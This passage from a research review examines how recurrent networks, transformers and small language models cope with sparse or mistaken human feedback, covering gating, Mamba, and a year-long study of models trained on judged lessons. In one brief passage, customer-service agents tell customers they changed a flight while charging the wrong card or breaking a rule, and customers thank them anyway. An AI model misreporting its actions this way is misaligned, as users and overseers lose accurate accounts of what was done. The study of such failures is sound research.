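When a is 0.1, the robot ignores the mistake, but it also ignores the first six comments after a real change of mind. If the person comments on one cup in ten, the robot makes about 70 cups before it switches. When a is 0.6, the robot responds to a change of mind at once but also obeys every mistake. The first "wrong" looks the same whether the person made a mistake or changed their mind, so a fixed value of a that makes the robot resist mistakes also delays its response to a real change of mind.

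A slow memory also takes longer to recover. The mistake lowers m by 2a, and each correct comment then multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − a. The gaps over all later comments add up to 2a/a = 2 for any a, so the slow memory spreads the error out without reducing its total. This helps if the robot only checks whether m is positive. But if it picks paper cups with probability (1 + m)/2, it makes the same expected number of wrong choices at either setting.

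### Silence and gates

Sparse feedback creates a further problem, because a robot may take a hundred steps between comments. If it treats silence as a signal of zero and updates m at every step, m shrinks toward zero. With a at 0.1, about 0.003 percent of the earlier praise remains after 100 silent steps. The next mistaken "wrong" then makes m negative, however much praise came before it. To keep half of the praise for 100 steps, a would have to be about 0.007, and a new comment would then hardly change m.

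*Gates* solve this problem by letting a vary. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step from its input and its current state. The two most common gated networks are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Tang, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition*, give equations for both. In their version of the GRU, each part c of the state follows the same rule as m:

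c′ = (1 − i)c + ig

Here g is the new content and i is the gate, which takes the place of a. A GRU could set i close to zero during silence, so that the memory stays intact, and raise it when a comment arrives. An LSTM has separate gates for keeping old content (k) and adding new content (i):

c′ = kc + ig

If both gates stay near 1, the LSTM can count "rights" minus "wrongs", as Advise does. After ten "rights", it would take eleven "wrongs" to make the count negative. A GRU can't count this way because its state stays between −1 and 1.

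These equations allow a network to resist wrong feedback, but whether it does depends on the gate weights it learns in training. If every comment in training is correct, acting on each one immediately works best, so training doesn't teach the network to be cautious.

### How much resistance is best

The best response to a contradictory comment depends on how often the teacher is wrong and how often the right answer changes. Suppose a teacher has a random error rate of 20 percent, and there is a probability h that the preferred cup changes before each comment. If the robot's probability for paper is p, it should first allow for a change:

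p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h

It should then multiply the odds of paper by 4 if the person approves of a paper cup, or divide them by 4 if the person says "wrong". After a long run of praise, the robot should switch to china after this many "wrongs" in a row:

| Chance of a change before each comment | "Wrongs" in a row before switching |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 20% | 1 |

The teacher is equally reliable in all three cases. A network that switches after one comment may therefore be responding correctly to a world that changes often, and one that switches only after five may be too slow for that world.

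### Networks that learn when to trust a signal

Recurrent networks can learn to make this adjustment. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained LSTMs on series of short games with two slot machines. At each step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. After training, the researchers froze the weights, so the network could learn about a new game only through its hidden state.

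In one experiment, the machines' chances of paying out changed during the game, slowly in some games and quickly in others. Only the rewards indicated which kind of game the network was in. The network lost less reward than two standard algorithms and less than the averaging rule above with a set to 0.5, its best fixed value. To see why, the researchers fitted the averaging rule to the network's choices. The value of a that best described its behaviour was higher in games that changed quickly. The same analysis found no such variation in the choices of a learner that used a fixed value of a.

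This is good evidence that a recurrent network can learn to adjust how readily it changes its choices in response to feedback. But the network had trained on many games with unreliable rewards. In another task in the same paper, the rewards were reliable. The network chose between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earned a point and the other of which always lost one. After training, it chose the right picture on every trial after the first, whichever picture it had tried first. It had learned to treat a single outcome as conclusive, so a false reward on the first trial would probably have misled it, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

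Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue that the hidden state of these agents works as a *belief state*, a summary of how likely each possible task is. They trained an LSTM on a game in which one of two machines always paid out and the other never did. The network tried one machine at random and then always chose the right one, earning an average of 9.5 points in ten tries. The researchers erased a second network's memory after every try, but after the first try they told it which machine was paying. It behaved the same way, which suggests that the first network's memory held little more than the identity of the paying machine.

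If a hidden state is a belief, its resistance to error depends on what the network learned about errors in training. Alver and Precup say their conclusion applies to any network with a memory, so it is no reason to expect a special advantage from recurrent networks. They also use it to explain their earlier finding that such networks perform poorly when rewards are sparse. Without a reward, the network has nothing to update its belief with.

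Some of what a network learns about errors can carry over to different error rates. In another set of games, Wang and colleagues gave the better machine a 90, 75 or 60 percent chance of paying out and the worse one 10, 25 or 40 percent, so each outcome was like a verdict on the chosen machine that was wrong 10, 25 or 40 percent of the time. Networks trained at the two lower error rates also did well at 40 percent, about as well as networks trained at that rate. Networks trained at 40 percent did relatively poorly in the other games, perhaps because the task was too hard to learn from. But training on any games where one machine's odds revealed the other's made networks worse at games where the odds were unrelated.

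### Waiting for evidence before reversing a choice

Experiments on *reversal learning* test more directly whether a network can ignore an occasional misleading signal without missing a real change. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) compared 40 recurrent networks with two monkeys on this task. The better of two options earned a reward 70 percent of the time and the worse one 30 percent, so three in ten choices of the better option went unrewarded even when the better option had not changed. At an unannounced point near the middle of each session, the options swapped reward rates.

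The networks and the monkeys both usually kept their choice after an isolated unrewarded trial and switched abruptly after several. Inside the networks, activity that represented the probability of a reversal rose after an unrewarded trial and fell after a rewarded one. The networks' choices depended on this activity, since they changed when the researchers altered it.

This persistence came from connections, formed during training, that sustained the units' activity and let the networks remember earlier outcomes. Each unit had a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a trial lasted 500 milliseconds, so without these connections a unit's activity would have fallen to about a hundred-billionth of its original value by the next trial. Kim and colleagues trained the networks to copy a statistical model that waits for enough evidence before it switches. The experiment therefore shows that recurrent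 networks can carry out this strategy, but not that they would learn it unaided.

Neither study involved sparse feedback from a person. The networks saw an outcome after every choice, and the misleading outcomes were random. The outcomes were also the rewards the networks were meant to maximise, whereas a teacher who says "wrong" only gives evidence about the task.

### Disturbances that grow or linger

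A recurrent network can also make an input error worse by feeding it back into later steps. Amini, Liu and Motee (2021), in *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise*, describe how far an error can push the hidden state away from its correct value:

new deviation ≤ λ × old deviation + κ × new input error

The number κ measures the network's sensitivity to its input, and λ measures its sensitivity to its own previous state. If λ is 0.9, at most 35 percent of a single disturbance remains after ten steps. If λ is 1.1, the disturbance could grow to 2.6 times its original size. In the averaging rule, λ is 1 − a, so errors always fade, but this isn't guaranteed in a general recurrent network.

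A network is called *stable* if λ is below 1. Amini and colleagues tested whether stable networks resist errors best. They trained simple recurrent networks to recognise handwritten digits, which the networks processed one row of pixels at a time, and then added random noise to the images.

| Training method | Noise level at which 10% of digits were misread | Size of the recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
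| Forced to be stable | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 3.96 |
| Penalty based on the theoretical limit above | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Penalty based on the estimated effect of noise | 1.83 | 2.96 |

The stable network was the least robust to noise and also the least accurate without it. Amini and colleagues suggest that forcing stability interfered with learning. All four networks had the same architecture, but the one trained with the best method tolerated about seven times as much noise as the one trained with the worst. This suggests that training matters more than recurrence. However, the noise affected every row of every image, unlike a rare wrong comment.

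Stability may matter more over long sequences. It is central to recent theory about *state-space models*, which are recurrent networks whose state changes by a simpler, mostly linear rule. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) concludes that stability is critical when a forecasting model uses a long history. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) proves that stable models are robust when their inputs change from some point onwards. Neither result concerns human feedback. A stable model may also lose a correct comment before the next one arrives, because the effect of old inputs fades.

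Tang and colleagues inserted a burst of noise into recorded speech. In some cells of their LSTM, the effect lasted almost until the end of the recording, while in the GRU it disappeared within a few frames. They also found that the LSTM's state changed smoothly because its past memory largely averaged out new input, whereas the GRU's state changed quickly. This fits the averaging rule, in which a slow memory reduces the immediate effect of an error but takes longer to lose it.

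Tang and colleagues conclude that the GRU is more robust to noise, but they measured changes in the hidden state, not how many more words the networks got wrong. A short memory also suits speech, because its basic sounds usually last no more than 50 frames. The GRU's quick forgetting could be a weakness in a robot that receives one comment every few minutes and so needs a long memory.

Networks can also rely too heavily on their latest inputs. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, trained several models to predict the electric current in a fusion device from 150 milliseconds of sensor readings. When Gupta corrupted the last readings, the LSTM's error rose by 212 percent, while the error of a model that used summary statistics, such as each sensor's average, rose by 37 percent. The LSTM had trained only on clean data, so it had never had to handle bad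 recent readings.

In the same study, randomly replacing readings with zeros raised the LSTM's error by up to 57 percent, but using the last valid reading instead of zero removed almost all of this increase. A feedback-augmented learner that records a missing comment as zero may also make larger errors. Repeating the last comment would be risky because one mistaken comment would look like many. A separate input that shows whether a comment has arrived would avoid both problems.

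### Comparisons with transformers

A transformer keeps earlier inputs available instead of having to compress them into a single state, and it uses *attention* to weight each one. So it can use a comment from a hundred steps ago without carrying it through every step in between, as long as the comment is still in its context. It could also learn to compare a doubtful comment with all the others.

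Direct comparisons on corrupted data have produced no consistent winner. *FUSION* (2025) compared an LSTM and a transformer at predicting artificial time series. On clean data, the LSTM was much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.119 compared with the transformer's 0.467. After the researchers removed 30 percent of the values and added noise and sudden shocks, the LSTM was less accurate than the transformer, with an error of 0.983 compared with 0.781.

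*Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder* (Shrestha and Papadopoulos, 2026) found almost no difference between the architectures. The networks identified which automated driving system was controlling a car from short recordings of its speed, steering, brakes and other signals. The table shows scores out of 1, averaged over the four possible answers, at the highest level of each kind of corruption.

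| Corruption | GRU | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| On/off signals that freeze, change late or flip | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Random noise and drift | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Related sensors disturbed together | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Readings shifted in time | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The kind of corruption mattered far more than the kind of network. Flipped on/off signals, which most resemble wrong "right" or "wrong" labels, did little harm, but the networks also received six continuous measurements and could often do without the on/off signals. Shifted readings did cause damage, which is relevant to human feedback because it often arrives late. A learner that handles reversed comments well may still fail when correct comments are attached to the wrong actions.

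### Learning from examples in the context

A network must be able to learn from correct feedback in its context before it can resist wrong feedback there. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and recurrent networks of matching size on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters and a ninth for the network to label. The test used new characters with arbitrary labels, so the network had to learn the labels from the sequence.

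The transformer learned to do this, but simple recurrent networks and LSTMs never did better than chance, even though the researchers tried many training settings. These recurrent networks did not use even correct labels, so false ones could not have misled them.

Differences in training explain much of why these recurrent networks failed to learn from their context when the LSTMs in the slot machine experiments did so well. Wang and colleagues changed the right answer from game to game, so their network had to use its recent rewards. Chan and colleagues kept each character's label fixed throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels in its weights. The transformer still learned to use the context under those conditions. Transformers therefore seem to acquire this ability more easily, at least from some kinds of data, but recurrent networks can acquire it when the training task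 requires it.

Transformers also tolerate some wrong examples in their context. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave transformers up to 100 input-output pairs and asked them to predict the output for a new input. The transformers coped well with moderate noise spread across all the outputs, but did badly when the researchers raised or lowered only a few outputs by a fixed amount. By the paper's formula, the estimated limit for this second kind of noise corresponds to errors in about 2.4 percent of the examples.

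This is a significant weakness because sparse wrong feedback is more like rare errors among mostly correct examples than like constant small noise. Training may reduce it. Cheng and colleagues found that adding evenly spread noise to the training examples made the transformers more robust to high levels of the same noise, but they did not report whether it also helped with rare errors.

Language models are vulnerable too. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave language models ten labelled examples and asked them to classify a new text. In one test, the models judged whether a tweet was hateful, using the most similar tweets as examples.

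| Wrong labels | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.4% | 74.6% |
| 10% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| 20% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 30% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 57.5% |

Accuracy fell gradually up to an error rate of 30 percent and then dropped sharply. Kang and colleagues then used a small set of correct labels to train a separate model that repairs the examples before the language model uses them. Across the different error rates, this raised Llama 2's average accuracy on the tweets from 63.7 to 70.2 percent. Both language models date from 2023 and newer ones may do better, but the results show that attention alone does not remove the influence of wrong labels.

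### A recurrent model that suppresses marked errors

The strongest evidence for a recurrent advantage comes from Mamba, a state-space model with a gate that depends on the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, analysed a one-layer version that learns to classify inputs from labelled examples. The gate gives example i a weight of:

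a_i × (1 − a_i+1) × (1 − a_i+2) × …

The product runs over all later inputs. The averaging rule gives this result when a can differ at every step. If the gate is 0.2 for an ordinary example and 0.001 for a suspicious one, the suspicious example adds almost nothing to the memory and barely reduces the weight of earlier examples.

Li and colleagues trained the model on prompts in which some examples contained an extra pattern and had random labels. They illustrate this with film reviews whose labels are wrong when they mention James Bond. They prove that the gate learns to suppress these corrupted examples, and that the model can still classify accurately when almost all the examples in a prompt are corrupted. The guarantee depends on training. For example, it covers test prompts with up to 80 percent corrupted examples if 40 percent of the training examples are corrupted and the test prompts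 are half as long as the training prompts.

The paper compares Mamba with a simplified linear transformer, which lacks Mamba's gate. The linear transformer works only when fewer than half of the examples are corrupted, much like a majority vote. It is easier to train, but it needs more examples than Mamba as the corrupted share approaches half. This doesn't show that Mamba is more robust than the transformers in modern language models, whose attention is more flexible. The paper cites earlier experiments in which Mamba outperformed transformers of similar size on some tasks with many corrupted examples, and others in which Mamba was worse at retrieving information from long contexts.

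The larger limitation is that each wrong label came with a visible sign. Any new patterns in the corrupted test examples were combinations of those seen in training. Some human errors have a similar sign. If the coffee robot's camera shows that a person is standing where they can't see the capsule holder, a network could learn to ignore that person's comments about it. But an accidental "wrong" looks the same as a deliberate one, so the gate can't detect the error. Mamba's gate also gives more weight to recent examples, so an unmarked error does more harm if it comes just before a decision.

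These comparisons suggest that a network resists a kind of error if resisting it improved performance during training. This is also true of transformers, including the one that learned to withstand corrupted rewards from trained attackers.

### Recurrent networks taught by people

At least one group, Perez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2020), has taught recurrent networks with occasional human corrections. In *Interactive Learning of Temporal Features for Control*, they used an LSTM for tasks in which a single camera image did not show everything the learner needed. In one task, a robot arm had to touch oranges on a conveyor belt and avoid pears. Each fruit passed the camera about 1.5 seconds before it reached the arm, so the robot had to remember what was coming. A person occasionally told it which way to change its movement. The robot learned to avoid all the pears within 20 minutes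 of teaching, and after 50 minutes it touched about 80 percent of the oranges.

Recurrent memory helped in a simulated car race with half of the view hidden. Trained on a simulated teacher's corrections, the full network reached 97 percent of the best score, while a version without recurrent memory reached 76 percent. Eight people also taught networks to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. None of them could do this by controlling the pendulum directly, but every network they taught with directional corrections learned to balance it. When they had to demonstrate the exact action instead, only half of the networks succeeded.

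Perez-Dattari and colleagues conclude that their correction method is more robust to mistaken feedback. This is plausible, since a person who can't balance a pendulum probably gives some wrong corrections. But the team did not measure how many corrections were wrong or vary the error rate. Both teaching methods used the same recurrent network, so recurrence can't explain the difference between them. The reason may be that people find it easier to suggest a direction than an exact action, and so make fewer mistakes.

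The hidden state also could not dilute wrong corrections, because the LSTM never received them. Its inputs were camera images and the robot's own actions, and it learned to predict the next image. Its memory helped the robot remember fruit, but the teacher's corrections trained only the part of the network that chose actions.

Most experiments that control the error rate, such as those by Najar and colleagues and earlier ones by Perez-Dattari's group, have used learners without recurrence. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) tested a 20 percent error rate with a statistical learner that adjusts its own learning rate. The learner began with large updates and reduced them as it gained experience, more gradually when some corrections were wrong. It still learned to control a pendulum well, although the errors disrupted a simpler version of the learner more easily.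 A learner can therefore adapt its response to unreliable feedback without a recurrent network.

### A test that could settle the question

A fair test would train different networks on the same task with the same feedback, and vary how often the feedback arrives and how it is wrong. A simple version could use the coffee robot's choice between paper and china cups, and add other decisions so that the teacher can be wrong about some and right about the rest.

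| Part of the test | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Networks | GRU, LSTM, Mamba and a transformer, with similar numbers of weights and equal effort spent on tuning |
| Simple comparisons | The averaging rule with the best fixed a, and a network with no memory |
| Frequency of comments | 2, 10 and 50 percent of steps |
| Error rate | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent |
| Type of error | Random, systematic (always wrong about the same decision) and late by several steps |
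| Changes of goal | None, one per session and several per session |
| Feedback during training | Always correct, random errors only, or all three types of error |
| Independent check | With and without an occasional task reward |

The last two rows of the table matter most for interpreting the results. If recurrence itself provides resistance, recurrent networks trained only on correct feedback should withstand errors better than a transformer trained the same way. If resistance comes from training, all four architectures should improve when trained with errors, and networks trained only on correct feedback should tend to follow the first wrong comment. Testing a network on systematic errors after training it on random ones would show whether the resistance carries over. The task reward should make the biggest difference for systematic errors, since the comments alone can't reveal them.

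The test should measure at least how often a network abandons a correct choice after one wrong comment, and how many correct comments it needs to switch after the goal changes. Total task reward would show whether the network strikes a good balance between resisting wrong comments and adapting to real changes. Researchers could also record how long a wrong comment affects the hidden state, but the comment's effect on behaviour matters more.

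Researchers should compare each network with a learner that makes the best possible use of the same comments. In a session of 200 steps with comments on 2 percent of them, the robot receives about four comments. Suppose it has no other information, each comment is about the same choice between two cups, and 20 percent of the comments are wrong at random. Even the best possible learner would pick the right cup only about 90 percent of the time. A network that reaches 88 percent may look unreliable, but it is doing nearly as well as possible.

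Each condition would need many training runs, because networks with the same design can perform quite differently. In the picture task, for example, only 43 percent of Wang and colleagues' runs reached the highest level of performance, even with their best network and settings. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two networks, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 63 runs of each. To limit the number of runs, the researchers could start with a few of the conditions in the table.

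Simulated teachers would be enough for the first stage. Because the question is about people, researchers could use a second stage to record people's comments on a fixed set of robot attempts, with the exact time of each comment, and check them against known right answers. Every network could then receive the same recordings, including the late comments and misplaced praise. A smaller live study would still be necessary, because people change how they teach when a learner ignores them.

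## Does refusing doubtful feedback pay over weeks of learning?

In what appears to be the longest test so far, refusing doubtful feedback helped a small language model for a few weeks, but almost all of the benefit was gone after two months. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on their own work from that day, in 127 runs of up to a year. Most other studies of learning from users cover one or a few rounds of training, too few to show whether a filter's small mistakes build up.

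### The daily loop

Most of the runs used the 0.6-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen3. Every day the model attempts 30 tasks, and after each attempt a simulated user reacts in words. A judge decides which attempts become *lessons*. Each night, training on that day's lessons and other recent ones makes the model more likely to repeat the accepted attempts. Training changes only a small set of added weights, which the model uses from the next morning.

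In four of the five experiments, the model worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It read a request, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60, and had 15 steps to search and buy. The shop scored each attempt from 0 to 100 by how well the purchase matched the request, and Kongsilp counted a score below 50 as a failure. Regular tests on 50 separate tasks measured progress.

The experiments compared five judges:

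| Judge | What it uses | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's score | Attempts that score at least 50 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give | Attempts that the user praised |
| Self | The model's own steps and purchase | Attempts that the model considers good |
| Self plus user | The same, and the user's words | Attempts that the model considers good |
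| Reaction reader | The request, the user's words and what the user did next | Attempts that a separate model thinks the user approved |

The first two are ideals that no deployed system has. The true outcome is an independent check on every attempt, and the stated verdict shows how well a judge could do if it never misread a reaction.

When any judge other than the true outcome rejects a purchase, the model gets one retry, with the user's comment as a hint. A successful retry becomes a lesson, and the model also learns to prefer it to the failed attempt.

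### Three versions of the reaction reader

The reaction reader is a second small model whose weights stay fixed throughout a run, so the learner can't influence its own judge. Without access to the result of an attempt, the reader classifies the user's reaction as "exactly right", "acceptable", "one part missed", "wrong" or "unclear". The learner abstains if the reaction is unclear or the reader's confidence is below a threshold.

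The first version of the reader learned from about 40,000 labelled reactions of real chatbot users and about 6,000 silent or noncommittal ones, and used a confidence threshold of 0.70. It classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with a confidence above 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold would not have prevented the mistake.

The second version learned from the judgements of a much larger model, which also wrote thousands of difficult examples, such as sarcasm and polite dissatisfaction. Kongsilp set its threshold at 0.65, the lowest value at which it wrongly accepted no more than 3 percent of the negative reactions in a test set. But the rate was 8.1 percent when Kongsilp tested the reader on booking and ordering conversations after leaving them out of the training data.

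The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, with a threshold of 0.80, and only then whether the verdict is good or bad, with a threshold of 0.70. Sarcasm, silence, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort should all fail the first check. But this version also learned from the larger model, which had misread about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions it had written itself, so using a larger model to read reactions may not solve the problem.

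### How the judges compared

The table shows average test scores after 14 days in the three WebShop experiments that included a reaction reader, with five runs for each judge. The plain user reacted with a fixed type of sentence for each outcome. The realistic user could also give up politely, answer vaguely or move on without comment.

| Reader and user | True outcome | Self plus user | Reaction reader |
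|---|---|---|---|
| First version, plain user | 62 | 16 | 40 |
| Second version, realistic user | 62 | 15 | 23 |
| Third version, realistic user | 63 | 19 | 45 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. In an earlier experiment, those that ignored the user averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14, compared with 14 for models that never learned. Kongsilp also let five models judge their own work using the user's words for a year. They peaked at about 52 on day 6, had fallen back to their starting score by day 14, and ended the year at 5. One model trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week to the end of the year. Three other ways of arranging the added weights, two of which froze what the model had learned earlier, did not prevent the decline.

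These scores mostly measure whether the model buys anything. Before training, it made a purchase in only 19 percent of test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After 14 days of training judged by the true outcome, it made a purchase in 99 percent, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Models that collapsed bought something in only 4 percent of tasks. A single bad lesson may be unusually harmful in this task, because the model learns not to buy from attempts that end without a purchase. Bad lessons might do less harm in a task that requires subtler skills.

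### Why the first night matters most

With the second version of the reader, two of the five runs scored 55 and 57, close to the true-outcome judge. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night and never recovered. On that night, each had learned from one, two or three conversations in which the user politely gave up. In one of these, the model had bought no loafers, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader classified this as "exactly right" with a confidence of 0.92.

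Kongsilp then ran the second and third versions on the same recorded reactions. The second misclassified 15.8 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, and the third misclassified 1.0 percent.

This difference matters a lot at the start, as a rough calculation shows. An untrained model fails to buy anything in about 24 of its 30 daily tasks, and the simulated user gives up after about half of those failures, or about 12 times a day. At 15.8 percent, the reader would accept about two of these give-ups on the first day. At 1.0 percent, it would accept about one every eight days. Even so, in one of the five runs with the third version, the reader accepted a give-up on the first night and the run fell to 0.

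The first night's lessons have a large effect because there are so few of them. Across the three WebShop experiments, the readers accepted no more than six attempts on the first night, so one failure could make up much of the training. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

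A collapsed model also cannot easily recover, because it produces almost no successful attempts that a judge could accept, and the nightly training keeps repeating its old lessons. Waiting for more lessons before training doesn't solve the problem if the judge keeps making the same mistake. When Kongsilp trained the model only after five new lessons had accumulated, and also reduced the weight of long attempts, two of five runs with the second version still collapsed.

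### Precision against quantity

The third version made fewer false accepts but also missed more real approval. It recognised 59 percent of plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks", compared with 70 percent for the second version. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome judge's 63. They then fell to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60. Including the fifth run, which collapsed, the average on day 60 was 15, about the same as a model that had never learned.

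Wrong lessons probably did not cause this decline, since only 2 to 10 percent of the accepted attempts in these four runs were failures. But the runs gained only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 with the true-outcome judge, and learned from only 10 to 13 percent of their successes. One reason is that the simulated user rarely gave a clear "yes". It praised or accepted 60 percent of perfect purchases, but only 10 percent of partly right ones.

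The rule for setting a confidence threshold assumes that ignoring a signal has no effect, but over weeks of training it may have one. Each night's training used roughly the latest 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 lessons a day, a lesson drops out after two or three nights, but at two a day it stays for more than three weeks. The model may therefore have memorised a few old attempts, as image classifiers memorise wrong labels, although these lessons were mostly right. Kongsilp did not test this explanation and describes the cause of the decline as unknown. Runs with the first version learned from even fewer attempts and kept their gains, but they lasted only 14 days. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would show whether scarcity alone causes the decline.

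The best balance between precision and quantity probably changes as the learner improves. Suppose a strict judge accepts 10 percent of successes and 1 percent of failures, while a lenient one accepts 50 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. The table shows how many lessons each would accept, on average, from 30 attempts.

| Stage | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| First day: 4 successes, 26 failures | 0.4 right, 0.3 wrong | 2 right, 2.6 wrong |
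| Later: 25 successes, 5 failures | 2.5 right, 0.05 wrong | 12.5 right, 0.5 wrong |

On the first day, more than half of the lenient judge's lessons are wrong. Later, only 4 percent are wrong, compared with 2 percent of the strict judge's, and the lenient judge provides five times as many lessons. A learner might therefore do best to start with a strict judge and make it more lenient as the learner's success rate rises. No run tested this, and the learner would need an independent check to know its success rate.

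The learner could also use an independent check to decide when to stop training. A model that stopped on day 14 would have kept its score on the fixed test tasks, because its weights would no longer change. Refusing feedback produced a real but temporary gain, which the system could have kept if it had detected the decline.

### When the user cannot see the result

The WebShop user always knew whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an AI-simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. The customer may not notice when an agent says it has changed a flight but has charged the wrong card or broken a rule. The agents practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days. Every three days they were tested on those tasks and on telecom tasks, which they never practised.

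Of the conversations that the third version of the reader accepted, only 20 percent had succeeded. In the other 80 percent, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The reader had interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers were mistaken about the result. As the impossibility results would predict, no method of reading reactions can recover information the user never had.

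The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed before training and after 30 days, averaged over three runs. The larger model has 1.7 billion weights.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| Larger, reaction reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| Smaller, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| Smaller, reaction reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

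The clearest harm was in the larger model's airline tasks. In conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 30 percent of failed airline tasks but 6 percent of successful ones. Rad and colleagues' measure of useful information, J, is therefore −0.24, so learning from approval favours failure. A likely reason is that the right response to some airline requests is a refusal, which customers seldom appreciate. In retail, the reader found approval after 50 percent of successes and 6 percent of failures, so J was 0.44. A single threshold for both kinds of task would hide this difference.

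Even perfect judgements did not guarantee overall improvement. About three quarters of the true-outcome judge's lessons came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often, and both models got worse at telecom. Learning only from successes may therefore narrow a model towards what it already does well. But the tests were small, and Kongsilp ran no untrained model for comparison, so changes of less than about 10 points may be due to chance.

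### How far the runs can be trusted

Kongsilp also found that, across 97 WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures, which then fill its lessons. It also comes largely from differences between judges. Without the true-outcome runs it was −0.61, and among self-judging runs alone the relationship was weak. The first-night comparison is better evidence that bad lessons cause collapse, because every model started at about the same level.

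The true-outcome runs are harder to compare with the others because every other judge's runs included retries and training on pairs of better and worse attempts. That extra training may have caused some of the decline in self-judging runs. Kongsilp did not test a self-judging model without retries or a true-outcome judge with them.

The third version of the reader also had an advantage in the shop because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second version fail. Its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the give-ups that had caused a collapse. The drop from 15.8 to 1.0 percent therefore shows that a targeted repair worked, but not that the reader would handle unfamiliar kinds of politeness. The runs don't establish that the third version is better. Three of five runs collapsed with the second version and one of five with the third, and chance alone would produce a difference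 at least that large in the third version's favour about a quarter of the time.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the one in the shop. Results from simulated users can carry over to people. *UserRL* (2025) trained conversational agents with simulated users and reports that the agents also worked well with real users in some evaluations. But Kongsilp's results depend heavily on how often users are polite about failure, and no one has measured that for this kind of assistant. Larger models may also judge their own work better and decline less.

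### How often real users give clear feedback

Studies of deployed chatbots suggest that clear approval is even scarcer than in Kongsilp's simulations. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. About 82 percent contained no explicit feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found positive feedback in 1.25 percent of the messages it classified from the same collection. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1 percent of replies.

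If 1 percent of attempts earned clear praise, a personal assistant that handles 30 tasks a day would get about one lesson every three days. Strict filtering is therefore a much bigger problem for a model that learns from one person than for a company with millions of users, which can discard nearly all its feedback and still have enough data.

Users complain more often than they praise, and their complaints can include what to change. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used complaints to build about 20,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After training on these pairs, the model Phi 3 won 34.9 percent of comparisons on a standard test of instruction following, up from 24.3 percent. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4, which wrote the better answers. When Phi 3 wrote the better answers itself, it won 29.0 percent.

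Jin and colleagues also had a model rewrite its answers in response to complaints and discarded the rewrites that scored worse than the originals. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent, although the complaints in that experiment came from simulated users. They concluded filtering for quality was essential.

Learning from complaints does not always help. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained two smaller models on the new answers. On long, complex questions, both models did worse when GPT-4o mini used the complaint than when it answered the original question afresh. On short questions, using the complaint helped in most cases.

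### Wrong approval from real users

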